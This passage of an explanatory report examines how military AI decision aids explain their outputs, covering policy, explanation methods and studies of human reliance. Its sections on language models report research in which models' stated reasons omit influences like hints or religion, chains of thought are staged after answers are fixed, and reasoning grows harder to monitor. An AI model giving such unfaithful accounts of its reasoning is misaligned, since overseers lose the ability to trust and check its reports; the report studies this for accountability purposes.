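Of these, only NATO names explainability as a principle, under the title "Explainability and Traceability". The principle's use of the word "appropriately" lets each member decide much of what it requires, and an army could argue that a clear manual and a thorough test report are enough. When the alliance revised its AI strategy in 2024, it reaffirmed the principle and acknowledged that more complex models had arrived, but Sullivan found no goals in the new text for making them explainable.

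Sullivan has a similar complaint about the Political Declaration, which leaves out explainability. Its promise of auditable methods and data offers transparency about what goes into a model but does not explain any individual output. He suspects that states lost interest in explainability because generative AI was advancing quickly and many people believe that the best-performing models are the hardest to explain.

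The British approach comes closest to requiring reasons for an AI system's outputs. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy, *Ambitious, safe, responsible*, includes a principle that the relevant people must appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, and that designers must build in ways to enable this. A person can hardly understand an output without some idea of the reasons for it. But the principle does not specify how much understanding is appropriate, so a supplier might meet it with user training and a confidence score.

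In Australia, The Cove finds that the March 2026 policy sets out principles but does not yet say what standard a commander must meet when acting on an AI recommendation. It says that, in practice, Australians deployed with allies work to whatever standard the ally has built into its targeting tool. As a stopgap, it suggests that operators read out the recommendation, its confidence score, the model's name and the origin of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each one before authorising a strike. This would give the commander useful context and leave a record, but it would not explain why the system made the recommendation.

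This pattern clearly serves the interests of armed forces. *Through a Glass, Darkly* (Marijan, 2025) distinguishes internal transparency, which helps a military's own operators understand a system, from external transparency towards other governments and the public. Militaries are more willing to promise internal transparency, and they tend to aim for a general understanding of how a system works. Marijan asks how well a commander would have to understand a system to be fairly held accountable, a question that none of the wording in the table answers.

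### US policy in 2026

The main US policy on lethal autonomy, Directive 3000.09, does not cover most of the software that commanders now use for advice. The directive, which the Pentagon reissued in January 2023, applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense summary says that these weapons must allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment, and must have performed well under realistic conditions. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, points out that the directive does not extend to systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or rank courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways think policymakers have neglected such systems because they wrongly assume that software which only advises leaves human judgment intact.

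The directive is also under revision. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to remove unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI and to update the directive within 90 days. Small Wars Journal's *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (2026) reports that Trump's memorandum calls for "rigorous oversight" without specifying who would provide it. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego, who still described the 2023 directive as core Pentagon policy, asked the defence secretary how any revision would protect testing and human judgment (Gallego, 2026). The 90 days ended on 3 September, so the 2023 wording may no longer be current.

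Congress has been considering rules that would cover decision aids. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill applies to AI used in targeting as well as autonomous weapons. According to Just Security, it would require that commanders or operators be able to supervise, intervene in or stop the use of force, ensure that it is lawful, and understand the context in which the system operates. It would also require training in how to question and override a system's outputs. The House version would order the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports, recommends or materially influences decisions about force, and to require that such systems be auditable and traceable. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* notes that this would extend the rules to mission planning, which Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think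 tank, called a "big change".

In July 2026 these were still bills, and the two chambers usually agree on a final text in December or January. Just Security finds that the proposals include little on how much time and information operators need, or which records investigators would need to reconstruct a decision. If enacted, the House provision would bring the scores in the river example under the Pentagon's main policy on autonomy for the first time, but the planner would not necessarily get reasons for them.

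### The hearing of September 2026

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that a person's approval may not be enough to keep AI-enabled decisions under human control. Their main concern is in the title of Oliverio's (2026) report, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing appears to be the one described in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan House body. The commission invited five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston, to discuss gaps in the rules and how policymakers could address them.

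In a joint statement of 15 June, included in the hearing record, more than 200 human rights groups and advocates called for an immediate halt to the use of AI in military "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to striking it. This goes much further than a demand for explanations. According to CounterVortex's *Rights groups call to end AI in warfare*, they believe a "human in the loop" cannot prevent the lethal consequences of faster targeting. If they are right, better explanations would not solve the problem either, at least where staff have about a minute per target.

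The strike on the girls' school in Minab had already led more than 120 House Democrats to ask the defence secretary, in March, what part, if any, AI had played in selecting targets, assessing intelligence and making legal determinations during the war (Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026)). Amanda Klasing, who represented Amnesty at the hearing, had complained in June that the authorities were no closer to explaining why the strike happened and who was responsible (Amnesty International USA's *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026)).

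AI's role in the strike was still unresolved on 23 October, when EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school as a target. The US military has confirmed only that it used AI tools in the Iran campaign as a whole. David Petraeus, a retired general, believes a person made the final decision, but this is his opinion and not a finding.

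Small Wars Journal reports that Kevin Baker, a technology scholar, blames an outdated database. The school had stopped being part of a Revolutionary Guard compound by 2016, but he argues that nobody had updated the entry. If he is right, an explanation that called the site a Revolutionary Guard compound could have been faithful to the system's data and still have misled the commander, who needed to know the date of the information. Even the date might not have been enough if commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence, as press accounts cited by Just Security indicate.

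## How AI explanations are made, and whether they are true to the system

An explanation can give the real reason for a system's output and still mislead a commander, for example if it repeats an outdated database entry. Many explanation methods cannot guarantee that the reason they give is the real one. Rule-based software can explain its output faithfully by displaying the rules it applied. Trained classifiers, planners that learn by simulation, and language models need a separate procedure to produce an explanation, and that explanation may not match what the system did.

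Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that a separate explanation of a black box can never match it completely. An explanation that reproduced everything the model computed would equal the model, making the original unnecessary. Any shorter explanation leaves something out, and in some decisions that omission can cause serious harm.

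### Heatmaps

A heatmap shows which parts of an image most affected a classifier's score for a particular label, such as "patrol boat". A method called RISE hides random parts of the image thousands of times and records how the score changes. It then overlays colour on the regions that affected the score most. RISE needs only the classifier's inputs and outputs. Another common method, Grad-CAM, works backwards from the score through the network's calculations, so it needs access to the model itself.

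Hensoldt and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by a German sensor maker and a research institute, gives the example of a submarine officer viewing a periscope image in which software has marked three vessels. The software labels two as civilian but gives no clear result for the third. The top label is "training ship", a fairly civilian category, at 28%, followed by the military category "patrol boat" at 20%. A warning appears on the screen, and the officer opens a heatmap for each label. The heatmaps show that the civilian label depended mostly on the boat's rigging and the military one on something at the bow. The officer zooms in and recognises a whaling harpoon. The vessel is a fishing boat, and the submarine dives deeper to avoid a collision.

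The heatmap helped by directing the officer's attention to the bow. It could not identify the harpoon or show whether the classifier had treated it as a gun, so the officer had to supply that knowledge. The example is also favourable. The screen is a mock-up, the authors picked the image, and they report no trial with naval officers. The officer opened the heatmaps only because the scores were low and close together. Classifiers can give high scores to wrong labels when an object was not in their training data, and if this one had given "patrol boat" 95%, the officer would have had no warning.

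Rudin shows two heatmaps for a photograph of a dog, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and they look essentially the same. The same features apparently counted as evidence for both labels, but someone who saw only the husky map might think that the classifier had recognised the dog by sensible features. Rudin writes that heatmaps tend to highlight edges whatever the label, and could look identical even if the model were always wrong. She criticises researchers for usually showing only the map for the correct label.

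The periscope display avoids this mistake by showing both maps. The officer learned something from comparing them because they differed. If both had marked the bow, the officer would have known where to look but not why the classifier favoured one label.

A heatmap can look sensible even when the network has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that several explanation methods produce plausible results for networks with random internal numbers. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because the standard analysis they used made many comparisons without correcting for chance. Méloux and colleagues want researchers to test explanations against explicit alternatives. An army could ask its supplier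 to run the heatmap method on an untrained copy of the classifier. If the maps hardly changed, they would reveal little about what the classifier had learned.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

Many aids take a list of facts and return a score. Feature attribution divides the score among those facts. The best-known version uses Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 as a fair way to divide a group's winnings among its members. In an AI decision aid, the inputs take the place of the members and the score takes the place of the winnings. The credit for input *i* is:

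$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the full set of *n* inputs, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the score when the aid has only the inputs in *S*. The term in square brackets is the amount that *i* adds to the score when it joins the group. The fraction weights that amount by the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. The result is the average amount that *i* adds to the score when the inputs are added one at a time, taken over every possible order.

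Suppose that the northern crossing in the river example has a bridge, and the aid scores the site from two reports. Report A says that the bridge is in good condition. Report B says that enemy artillery is out of range. With neither report the score is 0.40, with A alone it is 0.60, with B alone it is 0.50, and with both it is 0.90. Two inputs can come in only two orders:

| Order | Added by A (bridge) | Added by B (artillery) |
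|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 |
| B, then A | 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 | 0.50 − 0.40 = 0.10 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.20 |

The bridge gets a credit of 0.30 and the artillery 0.20, which together account for the whole rise from 0.40 to 0.90. The commander would probably see two bars on a chart, the longer one for the bridge. With 20 inputs there would be more than a million groups to score, so software usually estimates the credits from a sample of groups.

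The arithmetic is correct, but the chart could easily mislead the commander. Suppose the artillery report turns out to be worthless. Subtracting its credit from 0.90 leaves 0.70, which would put the northern site level with the southern one. But the score without report B is 0.60, so the aid would now recommend the south. The credit understates the loss because a sound bridge and safety from shellfire are each of limited use without the other. Separately the two reports add 0.20 and 0.10 to the score, but together they add 0.50. The formula splits the extra 0.20 equally between them, and the chart does not show that extra amount.

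The credits also depend on how the software fills in for a missing report. It might average the scores for the report's possible contents. The 0.60 for report A alone could be the average of 0.90 with the artillery out of range and 0.30 with it in range, if the software treats the two as equally likely. If it assumed that the artillery was in range three times out of four, the average would be 0.45. The artillery report would then get more credit, even though the aid, the reports and the final score were the same.

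The chart would also look the same if the bridge report were a month old, because Shapley values describe how the aid used its inputs, not whether those inputs are true.

Other methods build a simple model that imitates the complex one. LIME fits a simple model to the complex model's outputs for cases similar to the one in question, and uses the simple model as the explanation. The two models can agree on most cases while using different facts. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in that model, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, because race could matter in the simple model just by correlating with age and criminal history in the data.

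A staff could make the same mistake about the river. An imitation of the aid might attribute the northern site's score to a nearby road when the aid had used the firmness of the ground, which tends to be firmer near roads. If the enemy then cut the road, the planners would wrongly expect the score to fall.

### Counterfactuals

To produce a counterfactual explanation, the software changes one or more inputs in the original case and reruns the model, searching for the smallest change that produces a different recommendation. The user might read, "With enemy artillery in range of the northern bridge, the recommendation would be the southern site." If the northern score falls to 0.30 with artillery in range, as assumed above, the statement is true of the aid, because the software ran that case and recorded the result.

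This makes counterfactuals more reliable than most explanations and easier to act on. The planner knows which report to check and that a mistake in it would reverse the recommendation, which the Shapley chart did not show.

Counterfactual explanations cover only the changes that somebody tried. Several small changes may each reverse a recommendation, and a screen that shows one can hide the others. In the example, the recommendation also changes if the bridge report is missing, because the northern score is then 0.50.

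The search can also produce cases that would never occur, such as a river that is half as wide but just as deep and no faster. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, found that an earlier method applied to medical data had invented patients whose details were medically inconsistent. They instead used real records that differed in at most two details. A headquarters could do something similar with reports from past exercises, though it would have far fewer reports than a hospital has patients.

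### Planners trained in simulation

A planner that learned from simulated battles poses a different problem, because an account of its choice can be faithful and still useless. Suppose each side chooses one of ten moves in each of six turns, which allows a trillion different battles. Even if the program played only 100,000 of them before recommending the northern crossing, an officer reading the log at ten seconds a battle would need more than eleven days of nonstop reading. The log would also leave out the many earlier training games, in which the program adjusted the internal numbers it used to choose which moves to try.

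Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues (2019) note in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, a review for DARPA's explainable AI programme, that experts may understand an algorithm that is too complex for a layperson to follow. They suggest that developers could create alternative algorithms that are easier to explain. If a simpler planner replaces the original, its explanations can be faithful, though its plans may be worse. A planner that only imitates the original has the same weakness as ProPublica's model of COMPAS, because its explanations may not reflect how the original works.

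A shorter option is to summarise the simulated battles. Suppose the brigade crossed successfully in 900 out of 1,000 runs, and 80 of the 100 failures began with artillery hitting the bridge. The commander can understand this summary in seconds, and it accurately counts what happened in the simulator. It shows how the plan tends to fail, but not why the planner preferred it, and the results still depend on how the simulated enemy behaves.

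### A language model's reasons and its computation

A language model writes its answer one fragment at a time, choosing each fragment through a large calculation on internal numbers called activations. An ordinary user sees only the resulting text, which can contain two kinds of reasons. A self-explanation is a rationale the model gives with its answer or on request. A chain of thought is the working that many newer models write before they answer, though some products hide it from users.

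The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) doubts that models' explanations of their own answers come from genuine introspection. Asking a model for an explanation may change its answer, so the reasons it gives may not apply to the answer it would have given otherwise. Models also produce coherent but misleading rationales because they tend to agree with the user or to make things up.

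A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful, because the model uses the text it has already written as input for the rest. If the model writes that the northern banks are firm, that sentence can affect its recommendation. But the recommendation can also depend on things the model never wrote down.

### Testing whether models name the real cause

Researchers usually do not know what caused a model's answer, so they introduce a cause themselves and check whether the model's explanation mentions it. In one common design, they add a misleading hint to a multiple-choice question, for example that a professor favours answer C. If the hint leads the model to choose C, a faithful chain of thought should mention the hint.

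*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, using 498 questions. In the 10,276 cases where a hint changed the answer, the chain of thought acknowledged the hint between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Hints that pointed to the model's own earlier answer were acknowledged least often, at 35.5% across all models. Appeals to authority, such as a professor's opinion, were acknowledged 53.9% of the time. How often a model acknowledged hints depended more on which company had trained it, and how, than on its size.

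These rates depend on how acknowledgment is judged. When Young applied three methods to the same cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. An army that required, say, 80% acknowledgment would also have to specify the method for judging it.

Which text the user can see makes a great difference. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, searched the chain of thought and the final answer separately for words related to the hint. In the 10,506 cases where the model had followed a hint, these words appeared in the chain of thought but not the answer 55.4% of the time, in both 32.4% of the time, and in neither 11.8% of the time. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which did best in the first study, was among the worst here, with answers that left out a hint mentioned in its chain of thought in 92.5% of cases. In 819 cases, the answers of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained no hint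 words.

A word search is a crude test because it misses paraphrases and counts chains of thought that repeat the hint but don't include any statement that it influenced the answer. Still, a gap this wide suggests that an officer who reads only the final answer will often miss an influence that is stated in the chain of thought. A headquarters that wants to investigate decisions later should at least store the chain of thought, where the supplier makes it available.

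Planted hints are artificial, and a staff officer is unlikely to include a professor's opinion in a planning request. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) looked for influences that nobody had planted. They gave seven models pairs of job applications, loan requests and university applications that differed in one attribute, and recorded which attributes changed the decision without appearing among the model's stated reasons.

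Two versions of one loan application differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 approved one and rejected the other, and referred to the applicant's debts to justify both decisions. It called the debt-to-income ratio an insurmountable problem in the rejection, but said in the approval that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When its decision changed, it cited religion as a reason only 12.4% of the time.

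Most of the hidden effects Arcuschin and colleagues found were between about two and six points. In hiring, their method detected gender and race effects that Karvonen and Marks had already found by hand in 2025. It also found that two of Google's Gemma models favoured loan requests written in a formal tone. Nobody has shown that a military aid does the same with intelligence reports. If one did, it might rank a well-written report above a more accurate one from a tired patrol, and its stated reasons would probably not mention style.

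Training a model to reason at length did not solve the problem. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, which had this training, with a counterpart that lacked it, and found the same number of hidden influences in each model's loan decisions.

A chain of thought can also look like deliberation when the answer is already settled. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a small program, called a probe, to predict a model's final answer from its activations while the model was still writing. On a set of easier questions, which mostly tested recall, the probe could often predict the answer almost from the start, long before the text pointed to it. On graduate-level science questions, the answer became predictable from the text and from the activations at more similar rates. On a scale where zero means equal rates, DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on the easier questions and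 0.012 on the harder ones. GPT-OSS-120B scored 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the harder questions.

The written reasons may still be true when the model reaches its answer early, just as people recognise a familiar object before listing its features. But an early answer means that officers should not treat a long chain of thought about a routine question as evidence of careful analysis. Passages in which the model changed course were more informative, because they appeared almost only in responses where the probe also found a large shift.

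### The case for self-explanations

Mayne and colleagues reach a more favourable conclusion with a different test. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In one of their tasks, a model decides whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's decision about a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

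$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is 0.10 divided by 0.30, or 33%. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped more than other models' explanations of the same decision, even when those models were stronger. The explanations therefore contained some information about the model that an outsider could not work out.

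The explanations also achieved less than half of the possible improvement, and between 5% and 15% of them misled every predictor. For example, GPT-5.2 faced a dilemma in which driving straight on would kill four men and swerving would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

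These results are compatible with those of Young and of Arcuschin and colleagues, because an explanation can omit an influence that changes four decisions in a hundred and still help an observer predict most of the others. A self-explanation may be good enough for a planner who wants a rough idea of how an aid weighs speed against exposure to artillery. It is much weaker evidence for a legal adviser who needs to know that an improper factor played no part, since the tests show that models often leave such factors out.

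### Reading the network directly

Interpretability research tries to explain a network from its internal activity, without relying on what it writes. The most ambitious version would identify a model's parts and describe how they interact to produce its behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, December 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from that goal towards narrower practical problems.

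Anthropic's team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved hard to achieve, but translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its models, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to translate a language model's activations into text. The researchers train two copies of a model together. The first turns activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must carry. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6,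 the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test although its text never mentioned one. The researchers checked such findings with other methods.

That check was necessary because the training rewards good reconstruction, whether or not the descriptions are true. Two copies of a model could in principle pass information through wording that a human reader would misunderstand. In military use, a fluent translation of the activations could seem more authoritative than the model's own reasons, even if no one had shown that it was right in that case.

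Some researchers think the outlook for fuller explanations has improved. A long-standing obstacle was that single neurons, the small units of a network, seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal research essay from the company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that researchers misread this evidence and can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of parameters. He calls this a working hypothesis. A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that neurons can be described concisely and their activity predicted.

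If Goodfire is right, engineers will have a much better starting point for finding faults. A commander would still face the problem raised by the simulated battles, because a correct description of every neuron behind one recommendation would be far too long to read. Somebody would have to choose what to leave out and then show that the shorter version was still faithful to the system.

Written reasoning is becoming a less complete record of how models reach their answers. The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. Lindsey says the same of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and cites OpenAI's finding that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Most of the tests of written reasoning described above used older models, so their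 results may be too optimistic for the models headquarters use next.

### What a headquarters can get now

Only software simple enough to read can give a complete and faithful explanation today. Rudin argues that far more systems could be this simple. She finds that simple models often predict about as well as complex ones when the inputs are meaningful quantities in a table. Three rules based on age and past crimes predicted new arrests as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. In her work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models also helped her team find errors in the data.

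*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of interpretable models, says that plausible explanations of a black box can discourage people from looking for an equally accurate model that needs no separate explanation.

Much of the comparison between two river crossings uses quantities such as distances, bridge loads and travel times. An army could reasonably require a readable model for that task unless a supplier showed that a black box did clearly better. Rudin's evidence comes from courts and power grids, where nobody is trying to defeat the model, so the army would have to compare the two kinds of model itself. For images and free text, a short readable model is rarely an option, and the available explanations are partial.

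| System | Explanation available now | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written rules or a short readable model | The full calculation | Why the designers chose those rules |
| Black-box score from a table of facts | Reruns with changed inputs, Shapley values | Changes that nobody tried, joint effects |
| Image classifier | Heatmaps for the competing labels | What the classifier took the marked region to be |
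| Planner trained in simulation | Replays and counts of how plans failed | Why it preferred the plan, how the real enemy will act |
| Language model | Written reasons, reruns with changed inputs | Influences that the text omits |

Staff can get more from a language model's written reasons by treating them as an argument than as a record of what the model did. If the aid recommends the northern site because the banks are firm, an engineer can judge that reason by checking the banks, whatever caused the model to write it. To find out whether the model was really following the commander's known preference for the north, the staff would have to rerun the request without that preference.

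Translating a model's activations into text requires access to those internal numbers. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released trained versions of their tool for popular open models, so an army that runs such a model on its own computers could experiment with it. With a closed model, the army would depend on the supplier to run the tool and report the results.

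## What explanations do to military decisions in experiments

An officer who receives a faithful explanation can still make a worse decision than they would have made without it. The explanation may take too long to read, or it may be so convincing that the officer stops checking the facts. Researchers study how people react by giving them advice from an AI system or a human, varying the information that comes with it, and recording what they decide. Only a few of these experiments have involved military personnel, and even fewer have tested explanations.

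### Telling good reliance from bad

A planner who accepts the northern crossing the aid recommends without looking at the reports behind it may be showing automation bias, which is excessive reliance on automated advice. Algorithm aversion is the opposite error: rejecting algorithmic advice that one ought to follow, often in favour of a human's. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. They write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

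Appropriate reliance means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, stresses that this requires telling the two apart. A staff that accepts everything from an aid that is right 95% of the time will get good results but catch none of the errors.

An approval rate cannot show whether people have this ability. Suppose an aid recommends 100 strikes, of which 70 are sound and 30 are mistakes. The invented figures below show how a staff might respond with no explanation, with an explanation that helps them spot mistakes, and with one that is merely persuasive.

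| | No explanation | Informative explanation | Merely persuasive explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 46 | 60 | 48 |
| Right advice rejected | 24 | 10 | 22 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 14 | 10 | 22 |
| Wrong advice rejected | 16 | 20 | 8 |
| Approval rate | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 80 | 56 |

Both explanations raise the approval rate from 60% to 70%. The informative one reduces mistaken strikes from 14 to 10, while the persuasive one increases them to 22. A good explanation could also lower the approval rate if the staff had been approving too often.

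Even the full table does not show whether the advice changed anyone's mind, because a person may have reached the same answer alone. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants therefore made a first decision, saw the advice and then made a final one. Researchers can then calculate two rates:

$$\text{relative AI reliance} = \frac{\text{wrong first answers corrected after right advice}}{\text{all wrong first answers followed by right advice}}$$

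$$\text{relative self-reliance} = \frac{\text{right first answers kept despite wrong advice}}{\text{all right first answers followed by wrong advice}}$$

An explanation that helps people tell good advice from bad should increase how often they accept good advice or how often they reject bad advice, without reducing the other. If it only makes the advice more persuasive, they will accept more of both.

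### A replica targeting aid in Israel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, is the military study most directly relevant to explanations. The researchers built a detailed replica of a real AI targeting aid and used it in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. *AI for Military Support* (2026), a post on security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, Schneier on Security, reprints the abstract.

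The University of Haifa's project page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes an experimental survey in which participants would assess intelligence about a target, supplied by either an AI system or human analysts. The researchers wanted to know whether people would defer more to the AI because it seemed objective and efficient, or less because they worried about its limits and about who would be accountable.

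*The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) describes a study in which participants were less willing to approve a strike if an AI had supplied the intelligence than if human officers had, especially if they expected a lot of collateral damage. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias. Shereshevsky calls it a single study with clear limitations.

Adding "explainable AI" features narrowed the difference. According to the abstract, they reduced aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation of the recommendations. Shereshevsky makes the stronger claim that more detailed information "eliminated the gap between the groups". Neither account gives the percentages needed to judge how much this change matters.

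The extra information seems to have been source data rather than an explanation of the algorithm. A reader who summarised the paper in a comment on Schneier on Security describes three points of source data for each strike scenario. For a suspected command post, these might be a drone image, an intercepted call and an informant's report. Participants could use such data to judge the target for themselves, but would not learn how the software had weighed the three items or why it had ranked this building above another.

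If that description is right, the study supports a narrower requirement than its vocabulary suggests. It gives an army a reason to require suppliers to display the evidence behind a recommendation, but it doesn't support requiring heatmaps, Shapley values or a language model's account of its own reasoning, because participants saw none of these. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of AI-supported fact-checking, makes the same distinction between methods that encourage people to consider the evidence themselves and methods that help them understand the AI system and its reliability.

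Displaying evidence works with any kind of software and with a human analyst's report, and a legal adviser can check the evidence without technical training. But a person or program has to choose which items to display. An aid could find three signs of a command post and two signs of a family home, then accurately report the first three and omit the other two.

According to the same comment, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, but only the second included the explanatory data. If so, estimating the effect of the data requires comparing two separate experiments, which could also have differed in other ways, such as who took part or what was happening in the war at the time.

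### Closing the gap is not the same as deciding better

Suppose participants approved 60% of the strikes that human officers recommended and 50% of those that the software recommended. The source data could close that gap by raising approval of the software's recommendations to 60%, or by making participants more critical of human officers and so lowering approval of their recommendations to 50%. Aversion would disappear by this measure in both cases, but the measure would not show whether participants had approved more of the right strikes.

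The published results concern willingness to approve strikes and the difference between two sources of advice. They do not show that source data helped anyone reject a bad target. To test whether it does, the researchers would need scenarios with a correct answer, including some in which the recommendation was wrong.

The original gap was not necessarily a mistake either, since preferring human analysts is an error only if the software is at least as reliable. An officer who knew that human analysts had outperformed Maven at identifying tanks in early tests would have had good reason to trust the analysts more. Extra caution about an unfamiliar system may also be sensible when a strike is likely to kill many civilians.

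The finding of no automation bias has a similar limit, because it rests on comparing how often officers approve AI and human recommendations. An officer who approves 95% of human recommendations and 90% of AI recommendations is averse to AI by this comparison. But if only 70% of the AI recommendations are right, the officer is also relying on them too much.

This may partly explain why the experiment seems to contradict the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) cites newspapers' sources who said analysts were merely a "rubber stamp" for Lavender. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions within seconds were probably wrong. Citing a later *Washington Post* investigation, they attribute the pattern to the confidence levels that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If that is correct, senior officers made the important decision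 in advance, and an explanation on an analyst's screen would have done little to change it.

Survey conditions also differ from those in a targeting cell. Participants know that researchers are watching, and nobody dies if they choose badly. An analyst in a war may have a quota, an impatient superior and hundreds of targets left to review. According to the comment on Schneier's blog, men, people with conservative views and participants who felt more vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. Explaining how an algorithm works would not address a desire for revenge.

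### West Point cadets and the public

Kahn and colleagues tested something closer to automation bias as defined above, because their task had right answers. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. They had to check the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten more rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either ten or seven seconds for each.

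In most rounds, a teammate then gave a second opinion, and the cadet could keep or change their first answer. The experiment randomly varied whether the teammate was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether its advice was right. The comparison group came from a survey that Horowitz and Kahn ran in nine countries in 2022. From its 9,000 respondents, they selected 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university.

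No teammate in the experiment gave reasons for its identification. The results therefore show how often people follow wrong advice given without reasons, but not whether reasons would have helped.

In the easier rounds, where participants could work out the answer from the picture, wrong AI advice led cadets to change their answer less often than it did the public. Using a statistical model, Kahn and colleagues estimated the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. The paper also gives lower figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, but these appear to be shares of all easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

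The cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, which is close to guessing with two possible answers. Someone who is guessing has a fair reason to follow a second opinion, so part of the public's apparent bias may have been sensible. The difference in bias remained after the statistical model adjusted for practice scores, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training probably helped, but acknowledge they cannot prove it.

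Kahn and colleagues' figures for algorithm aversion are less informative. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4% of cases and the public in 45.1%, and conclude that both groups were more prone to aversion than to automation bias. But the 44.4% is a share of 516 rounds, and 236 cadets with five easier rounds each would have received AI advice in about 520. The 516 therefore seems to include nearly every easier round with AI advice, even those in which the cadet was right from the start and the AI agreed. If so, a cadet who kept a correct answer after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

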